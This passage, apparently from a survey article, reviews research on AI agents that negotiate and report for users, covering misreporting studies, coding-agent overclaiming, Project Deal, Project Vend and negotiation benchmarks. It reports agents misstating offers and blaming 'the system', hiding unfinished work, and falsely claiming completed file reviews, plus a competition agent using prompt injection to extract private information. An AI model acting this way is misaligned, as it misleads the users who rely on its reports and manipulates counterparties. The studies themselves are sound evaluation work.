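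The other agent's report in the same negotiation began "Great news" and correctly said that the offer of $43 had succeeded. An enthusiastic tone is therefore poor evidence that a report is flattering unless someone has checked it against the record.

In another negotiation, an agent told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the counterparty's proposal instead. It then blamed "the system" for finalising the deal, even though the user had not complained and was going to approve it anyway.

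One printed transcript shows an agent's private reasoning as it makes the same excuse to an active user. Two players were dividing two hats, three books and a ball. The user valued each hat at three points and each other item at one. The counterparty offered both hats, worth six points, but the agent reported an offer of both hats and the ball, worth seven, and the user approved it. The agent had been planning to propose that division itself, so it had probably misread the offer as the one it expected.

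While accepting the offer, the agent noticed the mistake and wrote in its private reasoning, "I misrepresented what agent_2 proposed." It considered going back to the user but worried that this would use one of its limited messages, and it decided that the ball was less important. When it had to request final approval, it told the user that it had agreed to the seven-point division and that the system was now asking for a different one. The user refused, and the talks continued.

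The false report flattered the agent and looks like a deliberate cover-up, but the agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone when it wrote it. In its reasoning just before the final request, the agent no longer mentions its mistake and treats the seven-point division as the one it had accepted. It had earlier told the user that this division was "now final", and it may have believed that message over the actual offer.

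Agents' mistakes can also make a deal look worse to the user than it is. In a game about dividing camping supplies, an agent told its user that a deal worth 16 points fell short of an "acceptable minimum" of 19, and recommended rejecting it. But 19 was only a soft target, and the user would have received 5 points without a deal. The opposing agent erred in the other direction. It told its own user that the other camper would get 13 points from the same division, when the true figure was 16, which made the deal look more one-sided in the user's favour than it was. Pan and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate kinds of misconduct, so the examples don't show which direction is more common.

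### Limits of the evidence

A language model played every user in this experiment. The choice of user model made little difference to misreporting. In a check on two games and three agent models, agents misreported in 13.0% of negotiations when GPT-5.6 Terra was the user, 11.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.5% with Claude Sonnet 5. People may still behave differently from all three, for instance by asking fewer questions or making it obvious that they hope for good news.

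Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided which messages counted as misconduct. Pan and colleagues compared its decisions with one author's labels for 229 turns from 20 negotiations. Sol's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls with missed cases and false alarms, was 0.90 for individual turns and 0.84 for whole negotiations. Sol was the best of four candidates on those same labels, so the scores may slightly overstate its accuracy on new cases. The two GPT models also had the lowest misreporting rates, possibly because a GPT judge is lenient towards them, although DeepSeek V4 Flash and one Qwen model had low rates too.

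The judge didn't record the direction of errors, which is the more serious limitation for the question of flattery. For each type of misconduct, it recorded whether and where the misconduct occurred, its confidence, a piece of evidence and a reason. The 13.0% figure therefore combines errors that make the news sound better than it was, errors that make it sound worse and errors that do neither. Pan and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could sort the existing misreports by direction without running new negotiations. Liu's benchmark tracks cases where the agent asks its user to approve an amount the counterparty hasn't offered, but this measure also combines errors in both directions.

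### Overstated success in other tasks

Neither experiment shows that negotiating agents flatter their users, so the claim that they do is an inference from other tasks. Most of the relevant research concerns coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 435 reports from real conversations with developers and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

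In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent wrote "Done" after passing 225 tests but sending its changes to the wrong place. Some errors favoured nobody, as when an agent reported 14 pending tasks and there were 10. The collection includes only claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong. Developers complain when something reported as working doesn't work, but they have much less reason to complain when the work is better than reported. Yang and colleagues also had a category for overstated success but none for understated success. The 69% therefore can't be taken as the share of all reporting errors that flatter the agent.

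Other experiments build the direction into the definition. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete properly, because a tool was broken or a file was missing. They define deception as a case where:

success judged from the report > success judged from the record

An agent's report can make a failure look like a success. Guo and colleagues found that when agents couldn't open a file they needed, GPT-4.1 gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 27.5% of cases, and Kimi-K2 did so in 97.5%. Agents concealed the problem much more often when the task required a strict format, such as a multiple-choice answer, which leaves little room to explain that they couldn't read the file.

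In *DecepEval* (2026), agents deceived more often in all three types of task when they were pressured in the prompt to report success. In one case, an agent was told that an honest report of unfinished code would be penalised, and it overstated how much it had completed even though it understood the defect. A user who tells a negotiating agent to come back with good news may create similar pressure, though Pan and colleagues did not test this in their experiment.

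Agents also overstate their work even when they aren't under pressure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within the models' working memory. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in about a fifth it admitted the gap.

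Smyth and colleagues distinguish hiding unfinished work from sycophancy because their prompts expressed no opinion for the agent to agree with. They didn't check for understatement, so an agent that read every file but claimed to have read only half would have counted as complete. Still, hiding unfinished work makes the agent look better, and every model did it in most of its incomplete reviews.

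This tendency does not seem to carry over to negotiation. Among the four models that took part in both experiments, those that overstated their file reviews seemed to misreport less to users during negotiations.

| Model | Misleading file reviews, share of all runs | Misreporting to an active user in negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57% | 4.6% |
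| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74% | 1.3% |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the experiments used different software and judges. But the two GPT models were the most misleading about files and the most accurate about negotiations, so results from coding can't be applied directly to bargaining. An agent that falsely claims to have opened every file avoids a lot of tedious work, while misquoting an offer saves none. The record of a short negotiation is also easier to keep straight. Agents therefore seem more likely to overstate their effort than to misreport a price. The agent that skipped the $42 counteroffer and reported that the other side had held firm was overstating its effort in much the same way as an agent that skips a file and claims to have read it.

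### Praise that no record contradicts

A negotiating agent can also flatter its user without misstating any facts. For example, it can call $700 a great price, and the user can't disprove this from the record of offers because nobody on the user's side knows what the buyer would have paid. Pan and colleagues' definition of misreporting would therefore not cover most praise of this kind.

Models praise users more freely when there is no clear answer to check against. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models gave users more praise than their answers deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, but in 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. The rates for moral reasoning were 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models mostly praised the answer and seldom the user's intelligence or effort.

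A verdict on a deal falls between these extremes, since the price is a definite number but whether it is a good price is a matter of judgement. Another difference is that the praise in that experiment was for the user's work, while a deal is largely the agent's own. The closest parallel in a negotiation would be an agent praising a strategy its user suggested. The experiment doesn't show whether models similarly overrate their own deals. An experimenter could test this by telling an agent the counterparty's limit after the sale and asking it to grade the result again.

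People tend to reward flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. They may be less satisfied once they discover that a report was false. In the conversations Yang and colleagues studied, developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages while dealing with a false report, compared with 18% of messages in other conversations. A seller who has accepted too little is less likely to find out than a developer whose program fails, because the seller sees only a completed sale. Participants in Anthropic's *Project Deal* did not notice when weaker agents got them worse deals.

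## Agents trading for people in real markets

Bargaining experiments usually involve invented goods and users, so nobody gains or loses from the final price. In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long market in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings. Anthropic has also let Claude run a small office shop, and Alibaba has tested a selling agent with users of its second-hand marketplace.

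### How Project Deal worked

Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt for each person's agent. Sellers gave an asking price and a minimum, and some participants asked for a particular style of bargaining. Each participant had a budget of $100. Afterwards they received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

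The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program called on them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They couldn't consult their users or ask them to approve anything.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same employees and belongings. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, an all-Opus one, and the employees didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to swap the goods.

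The short interviews left gaps unrelated to price. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent, arranging a day out with an employee's dog, excused a slow reply by claiming it had been busy since moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

### A bicycle, some ping-pong balls and a ruby

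An employee named Rowan wanted a bicycle and had asked his agent to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent advertised that it had up to $100 for the right bike. Celine's agent offered an old folding bike in need of repair for around $75 and said it was "open to talking it through". Rowan's agent pointed to the repairs and proposed to "meet in the middle at $55". Celine's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and Rowan's agent agreed.

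The proposal to meet in the middle at $55 wasn't a real compromise, because Rowan's agent hadn't made an offer yet. For $55 to be the middle, Rowan's agent would have had to bid $35.

Rowan's agent advertised for a bike and stated its $100 budget before any seller had appeared. Every participant had the same budget, so the figure itself revealed little, but the advertisement also told sellers that Rowan might spend all of it on a bike. The pleading tone came from Rowan's instructions, but the agent seems to have chosen to name the sum. The seller, Celine's agent, made little use of the information. It asked for $75 and lowered its price by $10 after one counteroffer.

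Whether $65 was a good price depends on Celine's minimum and Rowan's maximum, which don't appear in the conversation. In another of the four markets, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. If that agent respected Celine's minimum, the minimum was $38 or less. If the limits were $38 and $100, an equal split would have been $69, and $65 gave Celine 44% of the gap between them. If Rowan's real maximum was $70, Celine got 84%.

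In a smaller deal, an agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned in the same message that its user had allowed it to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. The seller's agent replied "I love this so much!" and, according to the blogger dgallitelli's analysis of the experiment and its technical appendix, sold the balls for $3. Both buyers' agents volunteered a spending limit, and neither seller's agent pushed the price up to it, much like the informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?*. Anthropic chose these conversations because they were entertaining, so the conversations don't show how often agents behaved this way.

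The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows how much an agent's opening price can matter. An Opus agent asked $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35 after a buyer bargained. The owner's instructions were the same, so the $20 difference in opening price came from the models. That difference makes up most of the $30 gap in sale price.

### Stronger and weaker models

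Users in the mixed markets were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so the comparison between models is the most reliable part of the experiment. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Items were 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

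Anthropic points out that the price effects could be overstated, since the models were assigned at random but the deals were not. An Opus agent that was better at finding keen buyers would get higher prices even if it haggled no better.

The average prices for each pairing, which dgallitelli took from the appendix, suggest where the difference arose.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Average price | Deals |
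|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

Opus sellers got $4.49 more on average than Haiku sellers when the buyer was Haiku, but almost the same when the buyer was Opus. Opus may therefore have gained as a seller mainly by charging Haiku buyers more, but each average covers a different mix of goods, so the pattern is only suggestive.

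The deal counts also give a rough idea of how much results varied by chance. The four markets produced 782 deals. If the 364 in the table came from the mixed markets, the two all-Opus markets produced the other 418, with 186 in the real one and 232 in its copy, even though both had the same people, goods and model.

Anthropic notes that *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated agents haggling over real consumer products, reached similar conclusions about model strength. Neither experiment shows whether stronger models win because they calculate better or because they are less ready to agree.

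### Did users notice?

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as fair. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could be close to 4 even if many deals were rated unfair, because ratings at opposite ends of the scale cancel out. If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, a Haiku user who overpaid for one item and sold another for too little could have rated both deals unfair and still averaged 4.

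Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their full set of purchases and sales from each market, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the sample is too small to support this firmly. The split would have had to reach 20 to 8 to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Participants were also ranking whole sets of trades, and getting an item they really wanted may have mattered more to them than a few dollars.

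Their task was easier than an ordinary user's in one respect, because they saw the results of all four markets side by side. Someone whose agent sold a bike for $38 normally couldn't know that a different agent could have sold it for $65.

### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants wanted a gentle agent. One, who would be trading with coworkers, wanted them to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". But another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Claude later read the interviews and marked which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. According to dgallitelli, about 41% had. Anthropic found that these instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, on what sellers earned after adjusting for their asking prices, or on what buyers paid.

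Before that adjustment, aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic instead measured how much of the gap between asking price and minimum each agent kept, the advantage shrank to about $1.

However, an asking price is also an instruction, and a more precise one than "be aggressive". If the higher asking prices caused the extra $6, these users improved their results through their instructions, by roughly 23 cents for each extra dollar asked. If they owned more valuable things, perhaps neither the asking price nor the tone helped. Either way, the null result applies to requests for tough bargaining, not to instructions in general.

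The result about instructions is also weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because participants chose their own instructions. Each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so Anthropic couldn't compare the same person's results under different instructions. People who ask for a tough agent may value their belongings more or want things that are harder to get cheaply, and either could hide a real benefit of tough instructions. Assigning instructions at random would avoid this problem. Any random mistakes Claude made in sorting the interviews would also have made the estimated effects smaller.

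The p-values Anthropic reports indicate roughly how large an effect the experiment could have missed. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. For sellers, the estimate of $0.95 has a p-value of 0.275, which puts it about 1.09 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about $0.87, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that, or $1.71, on either side of the estimate. The same calculation gives the other two intervals.

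| Effect of asking for aggressive bargaining | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points |
| Price received, allowing for asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.76 to +$2.66 |
| Price paid as a buyer | +$0.56 | −$3.33 to +$4.45 |

These intervals include effects large enough to be useful. Aggressive instructions could have saved buyers $2.45, as much as having Opus did, and could have earned sellers almost as much as the $2.68 they gained from Opus. Anthropic's conclusion that model quality "mattered much more" is therefore less certain than it sounds. For sellers, the estimated effects of Opus and aggressive instructions differ by $1.73, with a standard error of about $1.50 if the estimates are independent.

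The agents didn't ignore people's instructions about style. Rowan's agent, for example, kept up the cowboy act even when selling a toy dog. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, people bargained with Claude directly. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler. The prompt told the model that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit, but left prices, discounts and haggling to its judgement.

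The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into many discount codes over Slack, and others then used those codes to lower their own quoted prices. The model gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. After employees began ordering metal cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the model agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

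Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant such requests. The setting makes this plausible, since customers wrote to the shop much as they would to an assistant, and no user was there on the shop's side to object. But eagerness to please can't explain everything that went wrong, and some mistakes look more like poor business sense. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind, though accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. The model also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

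In the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* reported in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran the shop. The model received revised instructions, customer records and better web search, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which raised its prices and lengthened the waits it promised. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

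Part of the earlier underpricing evidently came from a lack of information, because looking up a cost doesn't make a model less eager to please. How much each change helped is unclear. Anthropic found that better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but the models and tools had also changed, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent that ran on the same model, set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. The manager rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. The generosity had partly moved from discounts to refunds and credits, and missing information about costs does not easily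 explain that shift. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

A proposed onion contract was both generous and unwise. An engineer asked the shop to set a price in advance for a large purchase in January. The manager found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and was ready to lock in the midpoint, $0.65, for 400 pounds. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose and gain if it fell, but it asked for nothing else in return for taking on the risk. The plan ended when another employee explained that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

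### Colleagues and strangers

Project Deal was a mild test of bargaining because the traders were colleagues. They would meet to hand over the goods and see each other at work afterwards, so some of them may have wanted a quick compromise. Half of the items sold for $12 or less, and people were spending a budget from their employer. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. If an agent announced its user's budget there, the user stood to lose little money, but a user buying a car from a stranger could lose far more. Every agent was a Claude model, so the experiment can't show how Claude's compromises would turn out against a counterparty that refuses to compromise.

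The shop's customers were colleagues too, and according to Anthropic, they tried to make the model misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. They treated this as a game with little money at stake, so they may have won discounts more often than ordinary shoppers would, but less often than a determined fraudster could. In the second phase, Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their newsroom. The reporters found various ways to get free goods, including a PlayStation 5, according to dgallitelli.

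*FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a selling agent that thousands of sellers have tested on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. One component tracks the buyer's offers, another chooses a move such as a counteroffer or a refusal, and a formula picks the price from a permitted range. The language model writes the message only after these steps, so the bargaining isn't left to its defaults. The system also picks a persuasion technique at random for each message. One technique is to emphasise the product's value, quality or "bottom price", so an agent that tells a buyer the seller's minimum may be doing what its designers intended.

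Kong and colleagues compared the full system with a plain language model. They measured how far the final price was above the seller's minimum, as a fraction of the gap between that minimum and the list price. The plain model reached a deal in 55.3% of conversations and kept an average of 4.8% of the gap, so it sold close to the minimum. The full system reached a deal in 69.3% and kept 15.4%. If these averages count failed talks as zero, the averages for completed deals alone were about 9% and 22%, still nearer the minimum than the list price.

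Adding only the component that tracks the buyer's offers raised the deal rate to 68.2% and the share of the gap to 14.9%, nearly as high as the full system. The plain model's low prices therefore seem to have come more from losing track of the offers than from a tendency to accommodate the buyer, since a more accurate record of the offers wouldn't make an accommodating agent hold out for more. These figures rely on GPT-4o's judgment of when each conversation had reached a deal and at what price. Kong and colleagues report no prices from completed sales on Xianyu.

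## How far instructions change the behaviour

Results so far conflict on whether telling an agent how to bargain improves the outcome. Anthropic found no significant benefit when people in Project Deal asked for tough haggling, but agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment earned more when a user advised them. Much of the conflict comes from grouping together instructions that ask different things of the agent.

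| Kind of instruction | Example | What the agent needs in order to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | "Get me the best price you can" | A good plan and a counterparty who will move |
| Manner | "Be friendly" or "negotiate hard" | An interpretation of the adjective |
| Numerical limit | "Never pay more than $750" | A comparison of two numbers |
| Procedure | "Open at $600 and counter twice before accepting" | A record of its own moves |
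| Confidentiality | "Don't tell the seller my budget" | A check on every message it sends |

An agent can always obey a numerical limit by refusing any price that breaks it. It can't guarantee that it will get the best price, and it can't tell whether it has done so unless it knows the counterparty's limit.

### Asking the agent to do its best

SocialReasoning-Bench, which Microsoft released in May 2026, tests the broadest kind of instruction, a request to act in the user's interest. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, which was prompted to reason step by step, and on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were set to reason at length. The counterparty was always Gemini 3 Flash on a medium setting, so differences in scores couldn't come from facing a different opponent.

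In the scheduling tasks, another person's agent requests a meeting with the user. The user's agent has a score between 0 and 1 for every time slot, and the requester's scores are the reverse, so the user's favourite slot is the requester's least favourite. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the requester always starts by proposing one that clashes with the user's appointments. In the marketplace tasks, the agent buys one product from a seller, who always makes the first offer, at a price above the buyer's maximum. Every negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

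Microsoft scores the result with outcome optimality, the surplus share defined earlier, which it extends to time slots. It scores the process with due diligence, the fraction of decisions in which the agent does what a fixed set of rules for a competent advocate would do. Such an advocate gathers information before acting, opens with a position that favours the user and concedes only after better options have run out. An agent that accepts the first offer and happens to get a good one therefore scores high on outcome optimality and low on due diligence.

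The agents booked almost every meeting and closed almost every sale, but all four models bought at or near the highest price the user would pay, so their outcome scores were close to 0. They scored higher on scheduling, though Microsoft reports that their average there was also below the midpoint.

Microsoft also sorted the tasks by whether each score reached 0.5. In scheduling, the agents reached 0.5 on both scores in more than half of the tasks, with GPT-4.1 at 63% and Gemini 3 Flash at 90%. In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 fell short on both scores in 95% of tasks, while the other three agents were diligent but got a poor price in roughly 90%.

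The scheduling figures are hard to reconcile with an average below the midpoint of 0.5. If 90% of Gemini's results scored at least 0.5, its average was at least 0.45, and it could be below 0.5 only if nearly all of those results were at or just above 0.5. The figures may come from different prompts.

Each model ran with both the basic prompt and the "defensive" one, which instructs the agent to press for the user's best outcome. With the defensive prompt, GPT-5.4's outcome score rose by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in the marketplace. GPT-4.1 barely changed in either, and the other two models fell in between. If the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100, a gain of 0.12 saves the user $4.80. That is worth adding a sentence or two to the prompt, but the seller still keeps most of the $40 between the two limits.

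The agents also had trouble with counterparties that Microsoft had designed to manipulate them through appeals to authority, claims that others had already agreed and, according to Microsoft's project page, instructions hidden in messages. In scheduling, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused such requests with any frequency, and the other three models ended up with much worse meeting times. Agents refused more often in the marketplace. When they did negotiate there, they got prices about as bad as those from ordinary sellers, which already had little room to get worse.

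### How a diligent buyer ends up paying the maximum

Even a careful buyer can get this result by splitting the difference. Suppose the range is again $60 to $100, the seller asks $130 and the buyer opens at $70. If the two sides match each other's concessions, they meet at $100, which is the buyer's maximum, and the outcome score is 0. Opening at $60, the seller's true minimum, lowers the price only to $95 and raises the score only to 0.125. To reach $80, the middle of the range, the buyer would have to open at $30. An agent that looked up the product, opened well below the asking price and conceded slowly would probably match the competent advocate at most steps but still pay far too much.

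The due diligence score also weights every decision equally, so an agent that makes nine sound moves and then one large concession scores 0.9, even if that concession gave away the user's whole surplus.

The agents may also have been inclined to close deals. A purchase at the buyer's maximum is worth no more to the user than no purchase, since both leave a surplus of zero. The agents would therefore have risked almost nothing by holding out for lower prices than the ones they accepted. In the camera market of Oh and colleagues, by contrast, buyers who conceded slowly lost many deals that were worth having. An agent trying only to maximise the user's surplus would have let more talks fail in Microsoft's marketplace. The almost perfect completion rate suggests that the agents treated the purchase as the task, even though they were encouraged to seek the best outcome.

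But the seller may also have held its price whatever the buyer did. To test this, a program that follows the rules defining due diligence could play the buyer against the same seller. Its average price would show how much a competent advocate can get.

A specific figure might help more than encouragement. In the house-sale experiment by Shah and colleagues, buyers whose target was the seller's minimum often paid exactly that. Real users seldom know the seller's minimum, so the result overstates how much a target would help them, but even a guess gives the agent a reference point other than the seller's opening price.

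Microsoft acknowledges that it scores negotiations the same way whoever the counterparty is. Pushing a senior executive to accept the user's preferred meeting slot could damage a relationship that matters more than the slot. A user who wants the model to compromise with executives but bargain hard with others would have to say so in the instructions.

### Warm and dominant agents

The largest test of negotiating manner is a competition at MIT. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Contestants practised on the sale of a used lamp and on a rental contract, then submitted a prompt that had to work in three negotiations: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale was only about price, while the other two covered several issues, which let both sides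 gain by trading concessions. Each agent met every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their prompts.

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, from 0 to 100, and checked some of its ratings by hand. They also used a score for dominance, and estimated:

result = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

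The coefficient β₁ is the change in the result associated with one more point of warmth, holding dominance constant. Each contestant appears in hundreds of negotiations, so the standard errors allow for correlation between results from the same contestant or the same pair.

Warm agents reached deals more often in both kinds of negotiation. When several issues were at stake, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value for the two sides combined. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents claimed less of the value and dominant agents claimed more. The main results for warmth have p-values below 0.01, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but p-values don't measure how much an extra point of warmth changes the outcome.

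A warm agent can earn less than a cold one in each completed deal and still earn more on average, because it reaches agreement more often. For example, a cold agent that gets 60% of the surplus when it agrees, but agrees only 60% of the time, would average 36%. A warm agent that gets 45% and agrees 90% of the time would average 40.5%.

Comparing only completed deals probably exaggerates how much worse warm agents do. A warm agent can reach agreement with difficult counterparties who would have walked away from a cold one, and those deals may well be on poor terms. They would then lower the warm agent's average even if it did just as well as the cold agent against everyone else.

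The competition also did not assign warmth at random. Contestants who asked for empathy may also have written better plans, and the equation has no measure of planning. The competition is therefore strong evidence that prompts change results, but weaker evidence that adding "be warm" to an existing prompt would change them.

Vaccaro and colleagues told all agents that they could walk away, which may have made impasses more common than in experiments without that instruction. Curhan, one of the researchers, expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will put up with rudeness. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the journal version in June 2026. That version covers more than 180,000 negotiations and reaches the same conclusions about warmth and dominance, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

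Tough instructions thus have two opposing effects. It is doubtful that this explains why they made no measurable difference in Project Deal, because tough sellers there showed no sign of losing sales.

The prompts that did best in the competition specified a procedure. The overall winner's agent had to reason through its goals, possible trades and the counterparty's priorities before making an offer. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, writing messages that told the other agent to disclose its private information. Some counterparties evidently followed these commands as well as their own prompts. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on both its user's instructions and whatever the counterparty can get it to read, and the two may conflict.

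### Prompts by people with money at stake

In the competition, one prompt had to cover three kinds of negotiation. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write for only one, the sale of a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide. After seeing good and bad examples, every participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for a buyer and one for a seller. The playbooks had to work even when the details of the sale changed, and participants could test drafts in simulated talks as often as they liked. Each participant was paid a bonus equal to their average surplus over both roles, divided by 1,000. Someone who split the surplus equally in both roles earned $2, and someone who took all of it earned $4.

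Everyone was paid for surplus, so they all had the same objective. Different results therefore can't reflect different wishes about price, fairness or speed, as they could in most experiments on defaults.

The results had two peaks, one at zero surplus and one at an equal split. The equal-split peak persisted even though the writers had a financial reason to do better and could test their drafts. It may reflect a default that the instructions did not change. It may also result from pairing similarly good playbooks, since one writer can do better only if another does worse.

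Imas and colleagues found that the prompt writers' personal characteristics accounted for about 16.9% of the variation in results, while embeddings of the prompts (long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) accounted for 63%. The second figure may be too high unless they tested the prediction on prompts they had set aside, because an embedding contains enough numbers to fit some of the variation by chance. Even so, what people wrote clearly mattered. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, results if anything varied more between agents than between people bargaining over the same car, and they tracked who had written the prompt when the same agent met different counterparties.

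Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency". They also describe a "specification hazard", in which a prompt, like an incomplete contract, leaves gaps that the model fills with an objective nobody can inspect.

Better models made little difference in this experiment. In Project Deal, the model mattered but the request for toughness did not, so the two studies' results conflict on both points. The amount of instruction may explain much of this. A playbook written only for used-car sales can specify how to open, how fast to concede and when to leave, which leaves the model little to decide. Project Deal's agents had only a short interview to guide them, so they had to make most of those choices themselves. Anthropic also tested only whether people had asked for aggressive bargaining, which is one feature of an instruction, whereas an embedding represents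 the whole instruction. Varying both the model and the length and precision of its instructions would test this explanation directly, but nobody has yet done so.

### Rules an agent can check for itself

Models follow exact rules far more reliably than vague wishes. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when agents act on their own and when they check with the user. It has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and similar matters. In each, a model sees a request and a proposed action, and chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios to provide a human reference.

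When the request left the matter open, ten models agreed with the students' majority on whether to act in 56.5% to 75.7% of scenarios. Pochampally then gave three of them a written policy that settled the answer. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was:

| Model | Agreement on whether to act, no stated rule | Balanced accuracy with a stated rule |
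|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.1% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.7% | 97.3% |

All six mistakes with the written policies were unnecessary questions, which took a moment of the user's time but cost no money. Rewriting the policy in a more structured form did not reliably improve the results, so ordinary sentences were good enough.

The scores in the two columns differ partly because there is no right answer when no rule exists. Each student agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios, so a model could hardly have scored 100%. This disagreement strengthens the practical case for a rule, because a user can't count on the agent to guess correctly what a request permits when three people can't agree on it.

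Wording also mattered less when models had a rule to follow. When they had no rule, asking the same question in five equivalent formats changed how often a model chose to act by 4.2 to 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy with a rule stayed at 97% or higher when the facts were paraphrased.

These rules were easier to follow than many that a user might give in a negotiation. Each applied to one decision at a time, and the model was given all the facts. A rule such as "counter twice before accepting" requires the agent to keep track of its moves over several rounds while the other side argues with it.

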